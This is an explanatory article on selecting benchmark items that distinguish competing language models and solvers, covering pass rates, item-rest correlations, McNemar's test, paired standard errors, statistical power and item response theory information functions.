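# Choosing benchmark items that separate competing systems

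## What does it mean for a test item to separate two systems?

A benchmark is a collection of problems that researchers give to computer systems to measure what the systems can do or to compare them. The systems may be language models that answer questions, or solvers, which are programs that search for the answer to a logical or mathematical problem. Each problem is called an item, or an instance in solver competitions. In the simplest case, a system either passes or fails each item, and its score is the number of items it passes, so every item counts equally.

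An item separates two systems when one passes it and the other fails. If both pass or both fail, the item adds the same amount to both scores and doesn't change the gap between them.

The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners have studied since at least the 1930s which questions distinguish strong students from weak ones. Solver researchers use the same idea. In *Discriminating Instance Generation for Automated Constraint Model Selection*, Gent, Hussain and colleagues (2014) wanted test problems for choosing among alternative formulations of a constraint problem, so they had no use for an instance that every formulation solves in a trivial time or that none solves in the time available. *The QBF Gallery 2023* (Heisinger, Pulina and Seidl, 2026) reports on an evaluation of solvers for quantified Boolean formulas (logical formulas containing "for all" and "there exists") and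 describes the organisers' task as finding formulas "neither too hard nor too easy". For language models, *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) draws explicitly on educational testing. A question too hard to be informative about a weak model may be informative about a strong one.

### A table of results

Researchers can record benchmark results in a table with a row for each system and a column for each item, using 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) calls this table a response matrix. The small example below is invented, and its bottom two rows describe the items instead of the systems.

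| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| System B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| System C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| System D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Pass rate | 100% | 0% | 50% | 25% | 75% | 25% | |
| Item-rest correlation | undefined | undefined | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.00 | −0.77 | |

Every system earns a point on item 1, and none earns a point on item 2. Removing both items lowers the scores to 3, 2, 1 and 1, but the order and the gaps stay the same.

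Only the other four items affect the order. Item 3 puts A and B ahead of C and D, item 4 puts A ahead of everyone, and item 5 puts D behind everyone. On those three items alone, the scores would be 3, 2, 1 and 0. Only D passes item 6. Like item 4, it separates one system from each of the other three, but it goes against the overall order and lifts D from last place into a tie with C. We can't tell from the table whether D has a skill that the others lack or item 6 has a wrong answer key.

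Real tables can have many columns like the first two. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, ran twelve language models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. All twelve models had the same result on 148 questions, over a third of the benchmark, so those questions separated no pair of models. Pall distinguishes a benchmark's nominal size from its "discriminative coverage", the part that separates systems, and observes that designers rarely report the difference.

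Each one or zero depends on a scoring rule as well as on the system. For a solver, the rule includes a time limit after which a run counts as a failure. The limit in the main tracks of the QBF Gallery was fifteen minutes, so a solver that would have finished in sixteen gets a zero. For a language model, the rule specifies which wordings of an answer to accept. Under strict text matching in Pall's study, a model could compute the right dividend, write "19,000 crore" where the reference answer had "Rs. 19,000 crore", and get a zero. Pall scored the same answers again with a separate language model as judge. Only one of the twelve models kept its rank, and the correlation between the two orderings was −0.27, which is too weak with twelve models to distinguish from no relation. Some items may therefore separate two systems only by how they format a number.

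### Pass rate and discrimination

A reference panel is the set of systems whose past results are used to describe the items. Here the panel is A, B, C and D. An item's pass rate, the share of the panel that passes it, is the simplest measure of difficulty. University of Washington's *Understanding Item Analyses*, a guide for instructors reading the results of their own exams, uses the pass rate as its difficulty index, so a higher "difficulty" means an easier question.

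An item's pass rate depends on the panel of systems that attempt it. Item 3 has a pass rate of 50% in the table, but it would have 100% with a panel of only A and B and 0% with only C and D, and it would not separate the systems in either of those panels. (Item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate systems' abilities and items' properties together, defines difficulty more exactly.) A designer also can't safely replace the panel with a judgement about which questions look hard. Pall labelled questions easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps they required, and the labels predicted the actual difficulty for only three of the twelve models. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), summarises an analysis of 22 language models and describes a similar mismatch on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Questions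 that their writers had rated at undergraduate, graduate and expert level had nearly the same median difficulty for the models. People and language models may find different questions hard, or the writers may have misjudged the difficulty for people too, and NIST leaves both explanations open.

An item's discrimination depends on which systems pass it, while its pass rate depends only on how many do. In item-response models, discrimination is how steeply the chance of passing an item rises with a system's overall ability. The University of Washington guide uses a simpler measure, the correlation between results on one item and scores on all the remaining items. This item-rest correlation ranges from −1 to 1. It is positive when the systems that pass the item also tend to do well on the others, and negative when they tend to do badly.

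Items 4 and 6 show why the distinction matters. Both have a pass rate of 25%, but they correlate differently with the systems' scores on the remaining items. Without item 4, the four systems score 3, 3, 2 and 2. The only system that passes item 4 is one of the two leaders, and the correlation is 0.58. Without item 6, the scores are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the correlation is −0.77 because the only system that passes item 6 is the weakest. The correlation is undefined for items 1 and 2 because all four systems got the same result on each.

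It helps to leave the item out of the score it is compared with. If item 6 stays in the total, D's point on it raises D's score, and the correlation weakens to −0.52. In a benchmark of a thousand items, one point hardly matters, and Truong and colleagues, among others, use the full total.

Every system except D, the weakest, passes item 5, yet the item's correlation with scores on the rest of the test is exactly zero. This is because D passes item 6, which raises D's score on the rest to 2, the same as the average of A, B and C. Without item 6, item 5 has a correlation of 0.52. In a test this short, a single stray item distorts the scores used to judge all the others.

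For classroom tests, the University of Washington guide rates an item's correlation with the rest of the test as good above 0.30 and poor below 0.10, and notes that values seldom exceed 0.50. *FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same statistic for a benchmark of 330 problems from current materials research. The scores of the six language models analysed differed on only 177 of the problems. Of those 177, 73% had a positive correlation with the rest of the benchmark, and the median correlation was 0.36. On the remaining problems, more than a quarter of the 177, the generally stronger models did not tend to score higher. Part of that must be chance, since a correlation computed from six systems has a standard error of roughly 0.4.

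An item's correlation with the total score should be positive if a single ability drives success on every item and more of it always makes success more likely. The systems that pass one item are then abler on average, so they are also more likely to pass any other item. Truong and colleagues prove from assumptions of this kind that the correlation must be positive, and they use violations to find faulty questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. A search guided by correlations found these questions faster than one guided only by how much the models' results varied on each question, which is good evidence that a middling pass rate does not by itself make an item sound. Human experts then examined the fifty most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks and, in the worst benchmark, confirmed flaws in 84% of the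 fifty.

One of the flawed items, from AIR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, is a real case like item 6. Its prompt is a request, in heavy slang, for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird", meaning a woman. Models that missed the slang wrote harmless stories about actual birds and scored better than models that understood the request.

A low or negative correlation is only a reason to examine the item. The proof assumes that the items measure a single ability, and a sound item that requires an unusual skill may not correlate positively with the total. In the University of Washington guide's example, most of an examination tests knowledge of facts and one question asks students to apply a principle. That question may correlate poorly with the total, but the course may still need it.

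### Floors and ceilings

One item that every system passes does little harm, but when most items are like that, the scores of different systems bunch together near the top of the scale. Testers call this a ceiling effect. A floor effect is the same crowding at the bottom. For example, if a psychologist gives preschool children an intelligence test designed for adults, most of them will score near the minimum, even though their abilities differ a good deal. The floor can also be above zero. On questions with five options, a system that guesses at random will get about 20% right.

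Chen and colleagues trained a second version of the language model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on materials science. On MaScQA, an older benchmark of 650 questions from an Indian graduate entrance examination, the two versions scored 94.8% and 94.9%. Both scores are close to the ceiling, and a difference of a tenth of a point can't support any conclusion about which version knows more. AI evaluators call such a benchmark saturated. On FrontierMat, the two versions scored 36.7% and 55.4%. This gap probably overstates somewhat how well FrontierMat separates the two, because the researchers used that benchmark to guide the second version's training. FrontierMat is far from its ceiling, but 129 of its problems did not separate the five general-purpose models in the study, because none of the models solved any of them.

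Organisers record how long each solver runs as well as whether it solves the instance, so an instance can separate two solvers that both solve it if one takes a second and the other ten minutes. An instance is at the ceiling when every solver answers within a few milliseconds, which Heisinger and colleagues describe as of limited value for comparison, and at the floor when every solver times out.

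### What the scores are for

Whether crowding at one end of the scale is a defect depends on what someone wants to learn from the scores. *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (ASCD, 2014), by the assessment specialist James Popham, describes how the psychologist Robert Glaser came to see this. During the Second World War, Glaser tested bomber-crew trainees. The military wanted the best candidates for a limited number of openings, so a good test was one that spread the trainees out. By the late 1950s he was working on teaching materials that their designers revised until practically every student learned the lesson. The students' scores then crowded near the maximum. Comparing students became pointless, but teachers could still see from the scores that the students had learned the lesson. In 1963 Glaser proposed interpreting such scores against a described body of knowledge or skill, without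 reference to other students.

Popham gives the example of a spelling test drawn from a list of 250 hard words. A student who spells 90% of the sample correctly might be at the 30th, 78th or 98th percentile, depending entirely on how other students did. The score also suggests that the student can spell about 90% of the full list. If the school has set 90% as its standard, the student is proficient.

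Benchmarks for computer systems serve the same three purposes: ranking systems, estimating a system's score on a whole body of tasks, and establishing that a system can or cannot do something. Popham insists that the difference lies in how people interpret a score, so one test can serve more than one purpose. The choice of items still limits how well the test serves each one. Removing items 1 and 2 from the table raises system A's score from 67% to 75% and lowers system D's from 33% to 25%. The order of the systems stays the same, but the estimate of what share of such tasks D can handle changes, and it gets worse if the six items were a fair sample.

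*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the study behind NIST's summary, makes a related distinction within estimation. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the particular questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is performance across the larger population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they have to account for chance in which questions the designers included. NIST points out that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

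The argument against very easy and very hard items applies only to ranking systems. Item 2 is the only item in the table that tests whether any of the four systems can do its task, and its column of zeros shows that none of them can.

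## Why do items that everyone passes or everyone fails say so little about which system is better?

When two systems, A and B, attempt the same items, only those that one passes and the other fails affect the difference between their scores. Statisticians call these items discordant. If A alone passes b items and B alone passes c, the difference is b − c.

That difference could be luck. If the two systems were equally good, each discordant item would be as likely to favour B as A, like the toss of a fair coin. Over b + c tosses, the difference b − c would average zero, with a standard deviation (the typical size of its random swings) of √(b + c). Dividing the observed difference by √(b + c) therefore compares it with what luck would produce. The square of that ratio is a statistic that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947:

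(b − c)² / (b + c)

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes McNemar's test as the standard way to compare two classifiers on the same data. Items that both systems pass or both fail don't appear in the test's formula, so adding more of them can't change the result.

### A worked example

In the invented example below, A and B first attempt 100 items. The second column adds 900 items that both systems pass.

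| | 100 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 48 | 948 |
| Only A passes | 12 | 12 |
| Only B passes | 4 | 4 |
| Neither passes | 36 | 36 |
| Score of A | 60% | 96.0% |
| Score of B | 52% | 95.2% |
| Gap | 8 points | 0.8 points |
| McNemar's statistic | 4 | 4 |
| Paired standard error of the gap | 3.9 points | 0.40 points |
| Unpaired standard error of the gap | 7.0 points | 0.92 points |

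The statistic is (12 − 4)² / 16 = 4 in both columns. If every item costs the same to run, the second test costs ten times as much as the first and provides no more evidence that A is better.

A statistic of 4 is just above 3.84, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. Equally good systems would produce a result this extreme about 4.6% of the time, according to an approximation that works best with many discordant items. The example has only sixteen, so the choice of method matters. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which presents a Yiddish language model, uses an exact version that calculates the probability directly from coin tosses, which gives 7.7% here. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) subtracts one from the difference before squaring, which lowers the statistic to 3.06. The evidence for A falls short of the 5% level by either method.

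The two tests can also disagree on a large benchmark. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared two language models on HellaSwag, which has 10,042 sentence-completion questions. Their scores differed by 0.46 points, which was significant by the approximate test (4.9%) but not by the exact one (5.4%).

The exact test also needs at least six discordant items to show a difference at the 5% level. If the systems are equally good, each discordant item is like a fair coin toss. Five tosses all land the same way one time in sixteen, or 6.25%, and six do so one time in thirty-two, or about 3%. A system that wins all five discordant items therefore hasn't been shown to be better at the 5% level, even if the benchmark has thousands of other items. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) applies this to a test of 60 tasks, where six one-sided wins make a gap of ten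 percentage points, so smaller gaps could not reach significance.

Items that both systems pass or both fail still affect the size of the gap. If the 1,000 items fairly represent a buyer's work, the buyer should know that A's advantage is less than one point. The added items don't change the evidence about which system is better, but they show that the choice matters less.

### Why comparing the two scores is weaker

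The last two rows of the table give the standard error of the gap, which is how much the gap would typically vary if the designers drew a fresh set of items. For a paired comparison on n items, it is

√{ [ (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ] / n }

An unpaired comparison uses only the two overall scores, p for A and q for B, as if each system had taken a separate test:

√{ [ p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) ] / n }

Counted in items, A leads by eight on both tests, and the paired standard error is about four on both. The unpaired standard error is 7.0 items on the short test and 9.2 on the long one. In the unpaired comparison, the lead is therefore only 1.14 standard errors on the short test, and the added items reduce it to 0.87. Both are below the 1.96 required for significance at the 5% level.

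Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains the gain from pairing with an exam analogy. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. If both students took the same exam, a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap. The unpaired formula allows for such a difference even when both systems answer the same items. In the example, 36 of A's 40 failures are on items that B also fails, yet the formula treats the two sets of failures as independent. Adding easy items makes this worse, because failures become rare and the formula then treats nearly every one as a separate chance event.

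Readers of a leaderboard often see only the overall scores, so they can't make the paired comparison. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that developers publish the differences between pairs of models with their paired standard errors. Kotawala reanalysed 40 comparisons between language models and found that the unpaired formula typically required 2.15 times as many items as the paired one.

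### What a fixed budget buys

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real difference. Researchers often aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level. The number of discordant items needed to reach that target depends on how unevenly they split between the two systems. About 29 are enough if A wins three quarters of them, but about 194 are needed if A wins only 60%. *Consistency Is Not Correction* covers the extreme case in which one system never loses an item to the other, and its sample sizes correspond to about eight expected discordant items.

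A designer can't select discordant items in advance, because identifying them requires running both systems. If A and B differ on 16% of items, as in the 100-item example, a test needs about 180 items to yield 29 discordant ones. If they differ on 4%, it needs about 725. Kotawala's formula, which also allows for chance variation in the number of discordant items, gives about 190 and 780. So a set on which the systems rarely differ can need four times as many items for the same power, provided that A wins the same share of the discordant items in both sets.

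That condition is important because Card and colleagues show that, for a fixed gap between two systems' scores, power rises when the systems agree on more items. If A leads by two points, the lead is easier to detect when the systems differ on 3% of items than when they differ on 26%, because A then wins a larger share of the items on which they differ. This doesn't contradict the argument so far, because a designer who replaces shared passes with discordant items usually widens the gap as well, but discordant items that split evenly between the systems only add noise.

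In Kotawala's figures for MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 multiple-choice questions, the second- and third-ranked models were 1.73 points apart, and about 780 questions would have been enough to detect that gap. The fifth- and sixth-ranked models were 1.88 points apart, but detecting that gap would have taken about 5,800 questions. These figures imply that only one model in the first pair was right on about 3% of the questions, and it was the better model nearly four fifths of the time. For the second pair, this happened on about 26% of the questions, and the better model was the one that was right only 54% of the time. Four of the nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten were so close that even 12,032 questions were too few to detect the gap with 80% power.

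Saturation leaves fewer items that one model passes and the other fails. Wang examined more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb for many benchmarks, two models of similar strength, each scoring p, differ on about p(1 − p) of the items. That is 25% of items when the models score 50%, but less than 5% when they score 95%.

*PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark of routing decisions in twelve languages, is near that end of the scale. Its main test has 322 items, and two of the five best systems differ, on average, on 3.6% of them, or about twelve items. At the stricter 1% significance level, the smallest gap the test would detect with 80% power is also 3.6 points. To reach that gap, one system in a typical pair would have to win practically every item on which the two differ. The largest gap among the five was 2.8 points.

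### Ranking more than two systems

If k of m systems pass an item, the item separates each of those k systems from each of the m − k that fail, for a total of k(m − k) pairs. This total is zero when every system fails or every system passes, and it is largest when half of them pass. In the previous section's four-system table, two systems pass item 3, so it separates four of the six pairs. An item that one or three systems pass separates three pairs.

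Pall applied this count to the twelve language models tested on Indian financial regulation. Twelve models form 66 pairs, and an item that six models pass separates 36 of them. An item that eleven pass still separates 11 pairs, because the model that fails differs from each of the others. An earlier draft of the study treated such items as almost useless, and Pall corrected it. The final version counts 72 items with exactly one pass or exactly one failure. The 134 items with the most even splits, a third of the benchmark, accounted for 69% of all the separations.

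Counting the pairs an item separates gives every pair equal weight, but readers of a ranking often care most about which system comes first. Suppose eighteen systems are ordered by ability, and each one passes every item that a weaker system passes. An item that nine systems pass separates 81 of the 153 pairs, the most possible, but it can't separate the best system from the second best because both pass it. Only an item that the best system passes and the other seventeen fail can separate those two, and it separates just 17 pairs in total.

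Real items roughly follow this pattern. *DualEval* (2026) reports results for eighteen language models on items that include two programming problems. Five models passed the first, and they were consistently among the strongest on other items. Sixteen passed the second, and the two that failed were the weakest overall. The first problem separates the leading five from the rest and the second identifies the weakest two, but neither ranks the leading five among themselves. *Robust Benchmark Set Selection for Boolean Constraint Solvers* (Hoos, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2013) likewise observes that instances of medium difficulty help to rank the weaker solvers, while hard ones are most useful for ranking the best.

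### Unsolved items cost more than trivial ones

McNemar's test treats a shared pass and a shared failure alike, but a shared failure can take far more computing time. A solver that can't solve an instance runs until the cutoff. With a cutoff of 900 seconds, as in the study by Hoos and colleagues, five solvers spend 75 minutes of computing time on one instance that none of them solves. If each solves an instance in a tenth of a second, the total is half a second. Adding 900 unsolved instances to the earlier example would therefore take a pair of solvers 450 hours of computing time, compared with three minutes for 900 of these trivial ones.

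Hoos and colleagues collected 2,589 instances from answer set programming, in which a solver searches for sets of facts that satisfy a list of logical rules. All three of their solvers failed on nearly 400 of these within the cutoff, and all three solved about 760 others in under 90 seconds each. Running the three solvers to the cutoff on the unsolved instances would take about 300 hours in total. Running them on the easy instances would take at most 57 hours, even though there were almost twice as many.

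The researchers discarded both groups and selected a smaller set from the remainder, aiming for 300 instances. One solver, clasp, needed 215 hours for the full collection and 25 for the selected set. The saving came from running fewer instances. The average time per instance was about five minutes in both cases, because the procedure had removed quick instances as well as ones that were too hard to solve.

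Language models don't usually run until a fixed cutoff, but hard items take more computation for them too. *GIM* (2026) tested 47 configurations of language models on tasks that combine several kinds of thinking. The amount of text that the models processed and produced per item grew roughly exponentially with the item's difficulty, because harder items led to longer chains of reasoning. A model that fails an item after a long chain of reasoning still only gets a zero for it.

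Wang accepts that difficulty can make up for a benchmark's small size, as designers of small, very hard benchmarks sometimes assume, but only when the items are important open problems. If a model solves one, nobody objects that the sample size is one, because success was so unlikely beforehand. But for the same reason, the evaluator should expect a failure, which gives almost no information. Once several systems can solve some of the items, the usual sample size requirements apply again.

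### Luck, partial credit and running time

The argument so far has assumed that each system always passes or always fails a given item, but many language models give different answers when asked the same question twice. If a model passes an item half the time, two runs will differ half the time, so some discordant items reflect only chance. Chance can also hide a real difference. If A passes an item 95% of the time and B 80% of the time, both will pass it in 76% of single comparisons, and someone who saw only one run of each might discard the item as too easy.

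Wang found that in paired comparisons of language models, this variation usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring around 50% would have to differ by about 11 points for the gap to be significant in an unpaired test. Pairing reduces this to about 8 points, and averaging many answers to each question as well reduces it to between 2 and 4. Evaluators who can't get more items can therefore still detect smaller differences by running the existing ones repeatedly.

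Repeating each question can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having a limited set of questions. Miller works through a case in which the chance of passing is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of a model's average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No amount of repetition can cut it by more than two thirds.

Partial credit also makes some shared failures useful. Two systems' programs may both fail an item, even though one passes 80% of its component tests and the other 20%. If the scoring rule records those fractions, the item separates the systems. McNemar's test no longer applies, but the systems can still be compared in pairs by taking the difference between their scores on each item and calculating the standard error of the average difference. Miller estimates that, under certain assumptions, 969 questions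 with fractional scores would be enough to detect a three-point gap. That estimate uses a variance of 1/9 for the differences, but Miller's formula gives 1/12 under the same assumptions, which reduces the number of questions to about 730.

Some ranking methods compare running times, so an instance that every solver finishes can still separate them. Under these methods, an instance that every solver completes after several minutes may be among the most useful in the set, even though it can't separate solvers by the number of instances solved. But when every solver reaches the cutoff, the organisers learn only that each would have needed longer. Hoos and colleagues therefore recommend keeping timeouts relatively rare.

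### Diminishing returns from more items

Even when new items are as useful as the old ones, each reduces the standard error less than the one before. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items.

Returns fall faster if the items resemble one another. MMLU-Pro covers fourteen subjects, and Kotawala found that the gap between the fourth- and fifth-ranked models came largely from particular subjects. If the questions were independent, 432 would be enough to detect that gap. After allowing for the grouping by subject, the requirement rose to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. For this pair, the 12,032 questions were worth only about 380 independent ones. Further questions from the same fourteen subjects would hardly help someone who wants to know which model would do better on other subjects. (Someone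 interested only in these fourteen doesn't need the correction.)

*Signal and Noise* (2025) tested the effect of benchmark size by drawing random samples from existing benchmarks. Larger samples separated models more reliably on every benchmark up to about 1,000 items, but some benchmarks improved little beyond that. The largest benchmark in the study had 33,000 items, which the researchers generated with the help of a language model. But its scores fluctuated more than any other benchmark's between successive saved versions of a model in training. A smaller set of better items can therefore give a clearer comparison.

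When a language model grades the answers, adding items may never make the scores reliable enough. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) measures reliability, roughly the share of the variation in average scores that reflects real differences between systems. A judge may favour some systems whatever the item, and adding items only measures that preference more precisely. With a single judge and unlimited items, reliability would level off at 0.60 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, and at 0.79 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. On three of the four benchmarks studied, two judges grading 30 items were more reliable than one judge could be with any number of items.

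## How hard should an item be, and for whom?

Designers can count the pairs that an item separates only after the systems have attempted it. Item response theory lets them estimate a system's chance of passing beforehand, from results on other items. A widely used version, the two-parameter logistic model, gives the chance P of a pass as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

θ (theta) stands for the system's ability, b for the item's difficulty and a for the item's discrimination. exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Ability and difficulty share one scale, and when they are equal the system passes half the time. If a is 1, a system passes 73% of the time when its ability is one unit above the item's difficulty, 88% at two units and 98% at four. At the same distances below, it passes 27%, 12% and 2% of the time. A larger a makes the chance of passing rise more steeply with ability around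 b.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding five to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the predictions, so researchers fix the scale by convention, often by giving abilities an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Some papers also multiply the discrimination, a, by 1.7 inside the formula, so an item with a discrimination of 1 in those papers has a discrimination of 1.7 here.

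Lord (1952), in *A Theory of Test Scores*, developed much of the theory with a curve based on the normal distribution. Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, adopted the logistic curve above, which makes the algebra easier. With the factor of 1.7, the two curves never differ by more than 0.01.

### How much one result reveals

Lord measured how well a test discriminates among people near a given ability by dividing the rate at which the expected score rises with ability by the standard deviation of scores at that ability. The rate matters because scores can vary little from one attempt to the next even when a test discriminates poorly. On a test far too hard for them, very weak examinees might average 0.30 points and somewhat stronger ones 0.31. Scores in both groups would hardly vary, yet the test couldn't separate the groups. Birnbaum called the square of Lord's ratio "information",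 and statisticians know it as Fisher information.

For a single item, the expected score is P, which rises with ability at the rate aP(1 − P). The standard deviation of a pass-or-fail result is √(P(1 − P)). Dividing the first by the second and squaring gives

I = a²P(1 − P)

The information from each item can be added together if passing one item doesn't change the chance that a system of given ability passes another. With enough items, the standard error of the estimated ability is about 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

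| Distance between ability and difficulty | Information, a = 1 | Items needed to match one at distance 0 (a = 1) | Information, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 1.3 | 0.420 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 5.5 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 14 | 0.001 |

An item one unit from the target difficulty still provides nearly four fifths of the maximum information, so designers don't need to hit the target exactly. At four units away, it takes about 14 items to provide as much information as one item at the target. These figures are the same whether the items are too easy or too hard.

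In this model, an item's difficulty also affects how often two systems get discordant results. Suppose system A is one unit abler than system B and every item has a discrimination of 1. On an item halfway between their abilities, A passes 62% of the time and B 38%, so their results differ 53% of the time. On an item three units easier, they differ only 10% of the time. In both cases, A passes and B fails in 73% of the discordant results, because the odds that a discordant result favours A are exp(a(θ_A − θ_B)), which doesn't depend on difficulty. By the calculation used earlier for McNemar's test, 80% power requires about 34 discordant items. Getting that many takes about 65 items at the halfway difficulty or 340 of the easier ones.

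Higher discrimination raises the share of discordant results that A wins: with a = 2, A would win 88% instead of 73%. Difficulty therefore determines how often two systems differ, but how reliably the better one wins in those cases depends on discrimination.

### Why the most discriminating items aren't always best

Doubling an item's discrimination, a, quadruples its peak information but halves the width of its information curve. In the table, the item with a = 2 is four times as informative as the other at distance 0 but less informative at distance 2. The curves cross at a distance of about 1.7. At distance 4, the item with a = 2 provides about a thirteenth as much information as the other.

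Birnbaum describes a perfectly discriminating item, which every system above a certain ability passes and every system below it fails. Thirty such items at the same difficulty would all give a system the same result, so 29 would be redundant. If their difficulties all differed, they would sort systems into 31 levels without error. A designer gains more from varying the difficulty of items when they discriminate more sharply.

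Some researchers avoid the complication by using Georg Rasch's one-parameter model, which gives every item the same discrimination. Birnbaum doubted that real items discriminate equally and looked at five multiple-choice tests of language skills taken by 3,805 people. The correlations between items and test scores varied at least five times as much as chance would explain. Even without the top and bottom 5% of items, the correlations ranged from about 0.31 to 0.67.

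Discrimination also affects how much a pass should count. Under the two-parameter model, the sum of the discriminations of the items a system passed contains everything its results reveal about its ability, and this sum doesn't depend on the items' difficulty. If two systems attempt the same equally discriminating items and each passes ten, they get the same ability estimate, even if one of them passed the ten hardest. That system doesn't get a higher estimate because it also failed easier items, and under the model those failures count against it by exactly as much as the harder passes count for it.

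### Guessing favours easier items

On a multiple-choice item, a system that doesn't know the answer may still pass. Birnbaum's three-parameter model allows for this with a chance level, c:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

If a system guesses blindly among four options, c is 0.25. The chance of passing then runs from 25% to 100%, and at θ = b it is halfway between them, at 62.5%. One might expect the item to be most informative there. Lord found in 1952 that the best point is "appreciably higher", and explained that multiple-choice results become less reliable as scores fall towards the chance level. The information is now

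I = a² × (1 − P)/P × ((P − c)/(1 − c))²

To find the peak, set the derivative to zero, which gives 2P² − P − c = 0. The solution is

P = (1 + √(1 + 8c)) / 4

With four options, the most informative item is therefore one that the system passes about 68% of the time.

| Answer format | Chance level | Most informative pass chance | Information at that point (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open answer | 0 | 50% | 0.250 |
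| Ten options | 0.10 | 59% | 0.206 |
| Four options | 0.25 | 68% | 0.155 |
| Yes or no | 0.50 | 81% | 0.090 |

Even at the best difficulty, it takes about 1.6 four-option items or 2.8 yes-or-no items to match one item with an open answer.

Guessing also makes it worse for an item to be too hard than too easy. If systems A and B are again one unit apart and each item has four options, about 460 items give 80% power when the items are three units too easy, but about 2,600 are needed when they are three units too hard. The two systems differ on 41% of the hard items, but A wins only 54% of those because most of the differences come from lucky guesses. A designer who is unsure how hard a multiple-choice item will be should therefore lean towards making it easier.

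These figures assume a chance level of one over the number of options. Weak systems can score below that level if a wrong answer is tempting, or above it if an option is obviously absurd.

Strong systems may also fail an item for reasons unrelated to ability, such as an ambiguous question. Magis (2013) studied a version of the model with both a chance level and a ceiling below 100% in *A note on the item information function of the four-parameter logistic model*. A ceiling lowers the pass rate at which an item is most informative, whereas guessing raises it. If the strongest systems pass an open-answer item only 90% of the time, the item is most informative for a system that passes it about 41% of the time.

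### Concentrated and spread tests

A designer with room for thirty items could give them all the same difficulty or spread them over a range. The table below compares the standard errors of two such tests, with a = 1 and no guessing. One has all thirty items at difficulty 0, and the other has ten each at difficulties −3, 0 and 3.

| Ability of the system | All items at 0 | Ten each at −3, 0 and 3 |
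|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 0.68 |

At ability 0, the concentrated test provides 30 × 0.25 = 7.5 units of information, so its standard error is 1/√7.5 = 0.37. In the spread test, the ten middle items provide 2.5 units and the other twenty add only 0.9, for a standard error of 0.54. At ability 3, the concentrated test's standard error rises to 0.86 because all its items are too easy. The spread test's standard error there is 0.58.

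The standard error of the difference between two systems of similar ability is √2 times the standard error for one system. Near ability 0, two systems would have to be about 1.0 units apart for the concentrated test to show a significant difference at the 5% level, and about 1.5 units apart for the spread test. Near ability 3, they would have to be about 2.4 units apart for the concentrated test and 1.6 for the spread test. The spread test would need about 66 items instead of 30 to match the concentrated test near ability 0, and the concentrated test would need about the same number to match the spread test near ability 3.

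The spread test isn't the best test at ability 3 either, since thirty items at difficulty 3 would reduce the standard error there to 0.37. Lord (1952) shows more generally, in *The Relation of Test Score to the Ability Underlying the Test*, that if all items are equally discriminating, a test of mixed difficulty discriminates less well near any one ability than a test whose items all suit that ability. Spreading the items loses some precision at each level but gives tolerable precision over a wider range.

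That sacrifice is smaller when the items discriminate poorly. *A Theory of Test Scores* compares hypothetical 100-item tests in which half the group would pass each item. When the correlation between items is only 0.06, the test discriminates about equally well across the whole group. At 0.20, it discriminates much better overall, but far more sharply in the middle of the group than at the ends. A designer whose items discriminate poorly can therefore concentrate them at one difficulty without losing much range.

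### Choosing the systems first

No item difficulty is best for every comparison, so a designer has to decide which systems the benchmark should tell apart before choosing the items. Lord criticised a rule of his day that ignored this: if an examination was to admit 30% of applicants, about 30% of them should know the answer to each question.

Lord's counterexample is a test that awards a single scholarship to the best of 100 candidates. Under the rule, the designer would choose items that only one or two of the candidates can answer. Lord instead recommends items that the two ablest candidates would each pass about half the time. Nearly half the group will pass each of these items if all 100 candidates are about equally able, but if the top two are far ahead, nobody else may pass any. The designer therefore can't use the whole group's pass rate to decide how hard the items should be.

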